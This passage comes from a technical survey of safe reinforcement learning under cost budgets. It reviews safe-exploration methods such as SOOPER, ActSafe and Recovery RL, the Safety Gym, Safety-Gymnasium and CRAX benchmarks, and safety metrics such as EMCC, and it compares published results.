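The fallback was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and stayed within budget throughout training. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved the reward and stayed within budget. But they had used the simulator-trained policy to collect that data, so the second fallback depended on the simulator too.

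These results are encouraging because the agent learned on a physical machine, where most of the methods in earlier sections have never been tried. The gap in the proof may matter little here, because the car follows commands fairly predictably and the learning policy therefore has few chances to repeat an action with a small probability of a very large cost.

### Choosing safe policies, stopping and recovering

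As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, also use a pessimistic model but never switch policies during an episode. Before each one, the agent chooses a whole policy from a set that it has certified as safe. The set starts with policies that the designers know to be safe. A new policy $\pi$ joins if it is close enough to some policy $\pi'$ already in the set:

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d .$$

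Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ in any plausible model, and $D$ limits how much the cost could rise if the agent followed $\pi$ instead.

This limit can be very strict. Suppose a task has 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and dynamics and costs that change by at most 1 per unit of action. If $\pi'$ leaves 5 units of the budget unused, the formula for $D$ allows a policy whose actions differ from those of $\pi'$ by only about 0.00005 at every step. As and colleagues therefore use a different, practical version for tasks with camera images, and report that it had significantly fewer violations than other methods.

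ActSafe explores in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the safe policy that visits the most uncertain parts of the model, which enlarges the safe set. It then maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. Wendl and colleagues, who include As, point out that the agent may earn very little during the first stage. SOOPER's uncertainty bonus lets the agent pursue reward while expanding the safe set.

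*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* presents MASE, which replaces the fallback policy with an emergency stop. The agent takes only actions it is confident will satisfy the per-step safety limit. If an action might lead to a state with no safe action, the agent stops beforehand and receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid the situation. Early in training, most stops are due to uncertainty. Later stops are more likely to reflect real danger, and the penalty accounts for this difference.

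Wendl and colleagues consider the emergency stop a restrictive assumption because the agent must be able to "stop time" in any state. A slow warehouse robot can nearly do this, but a helicopter in flight can't.

*Recovery RL* (2020) trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation appears likely. Before training the task policy, the agent learns from recorded data which zones lead to violations. This data presumably has to include some violations, so some harm has to occur while it is being collected, perhaps under controlled conditions.

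Recovery RL outperformed five earlier methods in tests on six simulated tasks and a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. It was 2 to 20 times as efficient as those methods in simulation and 3 times as efficient on the robot, by the paper's measure of the trade-off between task successes and violations. Because this measure compares violations with successes, the results don't show that the agent stayed within any particular budget.

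| Method | What triggers the intervention | What designers must supply | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Running total plus the fallback's predicted cost reaches the budget | Safe fallback, calibrated model, smoothness limits | Expected cost within budget in every episode (the proof has a gap if outcomes are random) |
| SAILR | An action adds too much risk compared with the fallback | Fallback that is safe from the start, estimate of its risk | Probability of failure close to the fallback's |
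| ActSafe | None during an episode; the agent runs only certified policies | Initial safe policies, calibrated model, smoothness limits | Expected cost within budget in every episode |
| MASE | No action is certain to be safe in the next state | Emergency stop, reliable uncertainty estimate | Per-step limits hold with high probability |
| Recovery RL | A violation appears likely | Recorded data about violations | None; the evidence is experimental |

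### Does the fallback already solve the problem?

A designer who can write a policy that stays within budget from any state the agent might reach has already solved much of the safety problem. In reply, As and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, as the two-button example in the first section showed. The fallback also doesn't have to be good at the task, and for many robots it can just brake and stand still.

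Wendl and colleagues tested a simple fallback, braking, on a navigation task after halving the size of the goal. Braking kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback trained to reach the larger goal. With either fallback, the learning policy failed to converge within 200 episodes when it started from scratch, so in this test the robot also needed to start with a policy that was already fairly good at the task.

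The fallback also limits which policies the agent can learn. Suppose the budget is 25 and the best route costs 10 up to a bridge and 12 after it, or 22 in total. If the fallback would need 16 to finish from the bridge, the predicted total there is 26, so the agent switches to the fallback. More data won't help, because 16 is the fallback's true cost. The regret theorem excludes this case by assuming that the fallback never costs more than the best safe policy. Without that assumption, Wendl and colleagues expect SOOPER to converge to the best policy from which the fallback can still finish within budget. This limit may not be severe in practice, since SOOPER reached the same final performance on a harder navigation task from three fallbacks with different levels of caution.

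### When the model is confidently wrong

The switching test depends on an accurate estimate of the fallback's cost. If the estimate is 5 but the true value is 8, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 18 will continue when it should have switched. The theory addresses this by assuming calibrated uncertainty, which holds for Gaussian processes when the dynamics are smooth enough and the designers know how smooth. Disagreement between neural networks is not guaranteed to be calibrated, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake about a state absent from that data.

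Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, and they point to methods that recalibrate the band against recorded outcomes. Designers can also increase the surcharge $\lambda$. On the pole task, a larger surcharge kept the agent within budget more consistently without a significant loss of reward. Wendl and colleagues also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The fallbacks had trained without disturbances, but SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks.

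But the disturbances affected the agent everywhere, so its networks could learn about them from ordinary data. Errors are more dangerous in places the agent has not visited, such as a patch of ice beyond the part of the track it knows. Recalibration can't detect these errors, because it relies on data from places the agent has already explored. A fallback that stays well under budget offers some protection, since an underestimate then has to be larger before the agent exceeds the budget.

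## Which benchmark tasks test these methods, and what do the results show?

Most experiments on trajectory budgets use simulated robots that have to complete a task without entering danger zones or breaking a speed limit. Researchers usually report the final policy's average cost per episode. Several methods finish training with an average cost close to the budget, but most exceed it during training. The ranking of methods varies between studies, partly because it depends on settings unrelated to safety.

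### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with three robots. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car steers by coordinating two wheels with separate motors. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk as well as navigate.

Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box to a marked spot. The robot earns reward for getting closer to its target and for reaching it.

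The robot can incur a cost from five kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Vases are fragile and pillars are fixed, and the robot shouldn't touch either. Gremlins move around, and the robot must avoid them. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs a cost. In the benchmark tasks, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, even if it hits two things at once, and 0 otherwise. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

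Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which later studies adopted. A policy that uses the whole budget is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps on average. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a learner that stayed exactly at the budget throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so such a learner would take 2.5 million.

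### Safety-Gymnasium: walls and speed limits

Safety Gym relied on a software package whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that package and added more tasks and robots, including a racing car and a four-legged ant.

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for travelling around a circle but incurs a cost for crossing the walls that cut across it. The task resembles one Achiam and colleagues used to test CPO. In the velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it runs too fast. The suite also has tasks with camera images, tasks for several agents, and tasks in which a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball. In one version of the hand task, a step incurs a cost of 1 if a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way.

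The same budget is much stricter on some tasks than on others. The table shows the average cost of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

| Task | Cost per episode without a constraint | Reduction needed to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 48 | 48% |
| Point Circle, level 1 | 203 | 88% |
| Car Button, level 1 | 399 | 94% |
| Ant velocity | 944 | 97% |

The velocity tasks test an expected-cost constraint, although they resemble tests of a per-step rule. A real speed limit applies at every moment, but a budget of 25 lets the ant exceed its limit for 25 steps in every episode.

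### Newer and smaller test problems

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite that runs thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. At its fastest, it simulates about a million steps per second, whereas Safety-Gymnasium reached between 3,000 and 20,000 on the same machine. Four of the new suite's eight tasks are versions of Goal, Push, Circle and the velocity task. In the others, a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged walker steps around danger zones, and an arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

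In some of these tasks, the cost of an unsafe step varies. A walker incurs less cost at the edge of a danger zone than in the middle, so the total cost is no longer a count of unsafe steps. The budget is always 25, although episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps. The arm, whose episodes last 200 steps, is therefore allowed an average cost of 0.125 per step, ten times as much as the robot in the 2,000-step Push task.

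*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite for comparing reinforcement learning with traditional control engineering. It can provide the equations of motion, which many control methods need, and add repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, measurements and mass. The Real-World RL suite, which supplied three of SOOPER's test tasks, adds difficulties such as delays and noise to standard control problems. HASARD (2025) uses the engine of a first-person shooter game to test agents that learn from images, and SafeOR-Gym (2025) covers problems in operations research.

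In small finite problems, such as the packet-streaming task in *DOPE*, the experimenter knows the transition probabilities and can calculate each policy's expected cost exactly, so a violation can't be due to sampling noise. Few robot experiments allow such a precise check of a zero-violation guarantee.

Ray and colleagues point out that Safety Gym supplies only the cost of each step, so users must choose the type of constraint and the threshold. Researchers have used its navigation tasks, or similar ones, to test expected-cost, CVaR, almost-sure and zero-cost constraints. The table shows what each group of tasks usually tests.

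| Tasks | Usual constraint |
|---|---|
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Expected total cost of the final policy |
| CRAX, safe-control-gym and SafeOR-Gym | Expected total cost |
| Pendulum swing-up (Sauté RL and Simmer) | Total cost of every trajectory |
| Small finite problems | Expected total cost of every training policy |
| Martian terrain grid (CoLSAFE-MDP) | Safety at every step |

### How two runs can tie and still differ

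A final policy's average cost can hide violations early in training and individual high-cost trajectories. The three invented training runs below show this. Each run lasts ten episodes of 1,000 steps and has a total cost of 250.

| Costs of the ten episodes | Cost rate | Average cost of the final policy | Average overshoot | Costliest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 every time | 0.025 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
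| 160, then 10 nine times | 0.025 | 10 | 0.54 | 160 |
| 125 twice and 0 eight times, from a single policy | 0.025 | 25 | 0 | 125 |

All three runs have the same cost rate, which is total cost divided by total steps. The second run has the best final policy, although the cost of its first episode was more than six times the budget. The third run matches the first on every measure except the highest episode cost.

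Average overshoot is a measure that Tomilin and colleagues call cumulative violation. If $\hat C(t)$ is the measured average cost per episode after $t$ of $T$ training steps, it equals

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt .$$

A value of 0.54 means that the average cost exceeded the budget by 54%, averaged over training. This measure is the strong violation from the earlier section, rescaled so that researchers can compare runs with different budgets and lengths. It ignores how costs vary between trajectories of the same policy, which is why the third run scores zero.

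The highest episode cost shows that variation, but it tends to be higher in longer runs, so it can only be compared fairly between runs of the same length. CVaR avoids this problem by averaging over a fixed fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs.

The share of episodes without any cost also helps show how unevenly costs are spread. When Wagner and colleagues ran CPO on the harder version of Point Goal with a budget of zero, the average cost per episode was 9.3, but 86% of episodes had no cost, so the other 14% averaged about 66.

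#### The longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of how long violations last, called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. For each trajectory, divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the trajectory's length.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of trajectories.
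3. Average the results over batches.

For example, two ten-step trajectories with costs of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 both have a total cost of 4, so their average cost and cost rate are the same. But the longest unsafe run takes up one tenth of the first trajectory and four tenths of the second. The longest-run metric would therefore be 0.1 for a batch containing only the first trajectory and 0.4 for a batch containing only the second.

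Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations are more harmful than occasional brief ones and less useful for learning, since brief violations near the boundary help the agent locate it. The claim about harm makes sense for overheating, where a machine may recover from short bursts but not from a long one. In collisions, though, four separate impacts could easily do more damage than one impact followed by three steps of contact.

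EMCC also helps when episodes can end early. For example, if a robot runs too fast for 17 steps and falls over at step 20, its cost of 17 is within a budget of 25, but its EMCC of 0.85 shows that it was unsafe for most of the episode.

However, EMCC depends on batch size because it uses the worst trajectory in each batch. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes have an unsafe run that lasts 40% of the episode, and the rest have none. With one episode per batch, EMCC is $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$. With ten, about 40% of batches contain a bad episode, and EMCC rises to 0.16 for the same behaviour. Eckel and colleagues used batches of 10 or 20 episodes for some algorithms and single episodes for others, which puts the algorithms with larger batches at a disadvantage.

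### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that have constraints. PPO and TRPO are similar algorithms, and both ignore cost. The results below are averages relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
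| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods but exceeded the budget on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods finished close to it. These results contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO stayed within its budget more consistently than a Lagrangian method did. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the original ones. They also left out the learned estimate of future danger that gave the original CPO a safety margin.

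The Lagrangian methods often stayed within budget by achieving very little. On the Doggo tasks, the PPO version earned almost no reward, and the TRPO version earned about 5% as much as unconstrained PPO. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot, and constrained agents learned to navigate safely with simpler robots. The constrained agents failed on Doggo because they had to learn to control a complex robot and navigate safely at the same time.

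### The SafePO results

Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, alongside Safety-Gymnasium and published results for a cost budget of 25. The table shows how many of the 20 easier navigation tasks and the six single-agent velocity tasks had an average final cost within that budget.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within budget | Velocity tasks within budget | Average navigation reward (PPO = 1) |
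|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0.36 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.30 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.67 |

CPO now did about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian on both safety and reward, possibly in part because of better code. On Point Goal, CPO's final cost was about 27 in SafePO, but about 50 when Ji and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's 2019 code. The difference was larger for FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem as CPO with simpler calculations. On Car Button, its cost was about 30 in SafePO and 150 with the original code.

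These counts are rough because each result averages only ten evaluation runs, so a cost of 27 may not differ meaningfully from 25. The rewards are also only a rough guide to what is possible, because on some tasks constrained algorithms earned much more than unconstrained PPO, which therefore had not found the best policy.

In Ji and colleagues' tables, 44 of the 48 results for constrained algorithms on the velocity tasks met the limit, although they write that every algorithm met it. Three of the four exceptions were small, but TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of about 60 on the humanoid task.

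During training, PPO-Lagrangian's costs spent more time far above or far below the budget than CPO's did, and PID control reduced the time far above it. This fits the argument that a plain Lagrange multiplier reacts too late.

### When cost rate and EMCC disagree

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on Circle2D, a set of four simple tasks with 50-step episodes and a budget of 5. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden and each step there uses 1 unit of the budget. The best safe policy goes around the outside and enters through a safe corridor on the far side. The hardest version adds other safe inlets, where the agent can get stuck without finding the corridor.

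The table shows results for three of the algorithms on that version. WCSAC is the CVaR method discussed earlier. EMCC here averages only the worst tenth of batches in each third of training.

| Measure | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, last third of training | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cost rate | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average cost of the final policy | 9.0 | 8.3 | 0.01 |

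CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, equivalent to 5.5 per episode. But in the last third of training, WCSAC's worst batches had unsafe runs that lasted half an episode, compared with a fifth for CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. Since CPO had the larger batches, the true difference may be greater. However, anyone who wanted to use the final policy would prefer WCSAC, because CPO's final policy was over budget.

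TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC in the last third, even though its agent no longer avoided the forbidden area. The agent went straight through it to the centre, taking about 9 unsafe steps in every episode, and had the highest cost rate of the three. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the average cost, which makes this kind of failure easy to spot.

On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, EMCC fell during training for CPO. For TRPO-Lagrangian, it had fallen by the end of training on two of the three. Algorithms that reuse old data showed no consistent improvement, although Ray and colleagues had expected stored experience to help. They reasoned that an agent that discards its data has to keep having accidents to learn about them. The algorithms that reuse data may simply have used it to pursue reward. On the hopper's velocity task, two of them ended with costs more than ten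 times the budget.

In the same tests, CPO's final policies on Point Goal had an average cost of 42.6, and the worst half of episodes averaged 85.2. That is exactly twice the overall average, so the other half must have had zero cost.

### The largest recent comparison

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained algorithms and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the 2019 runs with Point and Car, and each result averages ten runs. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25.

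| Method | How it handles cost | Safe results (of 24) | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Solves a problem similar to CPO's | 20 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier with a controller | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while over budget | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 12 | 1 |
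| PPO with Sauté RL | Tracks the remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but often earned little reward. On the hardest version of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 7 with a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56 with a cost of 23.5. FOCOPS did well at navigation and reaching, but some of its results were safe because it barely moved. On the easiest spider task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 0.4, compared with 15.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

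A strict cutoff exaggerates some differences between methods. PID Lagrangian failed four of the eight tasks at the middle level, but its costs on those four were between 25.2 and 26.5. The fixed-penalty method failed five, with a cost of 333 on one of them. PPO stayed within the budget on two of the easiest tasks, so the budget there does not constrain an agent trained only to maximize reward.

On the hardest version of Point Goal, unconstrained PPO earned less than half as much reward as P3O. The best unconstrained policy can always earn at least as much as the best constrained one, so PPO must have trained poorly on this task. P3O's advantage over the other methods may therefore partly reflect how well each method trained, not just how it handles constraints.

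#### Overspending on the way to a safe policy

Tomilin and colleagues also measured average overshoot on the easiest tasks for four of the methods: PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest overshoot on every task except Circle. On the humanoid velocity task, it exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average during training, although its final policy had a cost of only 19.3. PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian also exceeded the budget during training on that task but finished within it.

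On every task where PID Lagrangian or PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the constraint limit, PID Lagrangian exceeded it by less, as in the original PID experiments. All four methods exceeded the limit noticeably on Push and Circle, as one would expect without a safe starting policy.

Tomilin and colleagues found that starting from a policy trained only for reward didn't improve safety on the hardest version of the arm task, where every method except FOCOPS finished over budget. Training first on easier versions raised the reward of every method except PID Lagrangian.

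Learning from camera images was even harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the tested methods learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint. On the other three, constrained agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget than they did with ordinary sensor readings.

### How much depends on settings

Some settings change the ranking of methods even though they have no direct connection with cost. PPO, for example, limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O on Push rose from 25–34 to more than 80. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had earned about 50, while their costs stayed close to 25.

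Different learning rates for the Lagrange multiplier probably explain some disagreements between studies. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 19.0 on Point Goal in the SafePO results and −1.6 in Eckel and colleagues' experiments, with similar final costs. SafePO used a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, seven times the value that Eckel and colleagues list. Other details also differed, so the cause of this gap is uncertain.

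Sauté RL's low score in the CRAX comparison also depends heavily on its settings. The penalty for exhausting the budget was only 1 per step, which may be too small to deter the agent, as in the earlier shortcut example. Raising the penalty to 20 reduced the cost on Point Goal from 94 to 12, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2. Raising the cost discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so that later costs were discounted less, reduced both cost and reward to almost zero. Tomilin and colleagues did not test Sauté RL without cost discounting, although its designers had removed the discount in their own experiments.

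Results also vary by chance from run to run. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest tasks to find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average, and with five runs about 22%. Ray and colleagues and Eckel and colleagues both used three runs, so small differences in their results are weak evidence that one method is better than another. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, which can happen when three runs agree by luck.

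The budget affects the results more predictably. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Reducing the budget from 25 to 15 lowered reward more than increasing it from 25 to 35 raised it. This matches the theory of occupancy measures, in which each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before.

Wagner and colleagues point out that when the budget is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because the cost can never fall below the budget. If the multiplier overshoots, it can't come back down. They trained ten existing algorithms with a zero budget on the harder version of Point Goal, and the final average costs ranged from 8.7 to 110. The highest is more than four times the customary budget, so setting a strict limit does little by itself to keep an algorithm's costs within it.

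### Simulated harm and real machines

Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. A Safety Gym hazard is a circle with no physical effect, so the robot drives through undamaged and the episode continues. The next episode starts with a new layout. On a real machine, a collision might end the experiment, so an algorithm that needs thousands of violations to learn may be unusable even if its final policy is good.

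This much training is also unrealistic for most machines. In CRAX, each step of the Point robot lasts 0.008 seconds, so 500 million steps equal about 46 days of continuous driving. At an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the total cost would be 12.5 million.

Researchers have tested few of these methods on hardware. SOOPER, tested on a race car, and Recovery RL, tested on an obstacle-avoiding robot, are exceptions, and both methods started with prior knowledge. Ji and colleagues list moving policies from Safety-Gymnasium to physical robots as future work and warn that their results may not carry over to complex real applications.

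The large comparisons also omit some of the methods designed to be safe from the first episode. The CRAX comparison includes no methods that learn a model of the environment, such as SOOPER and ActSafe. These methods also need a safe starting policy or fallback, so a fair comparison would have to give every method the same one.
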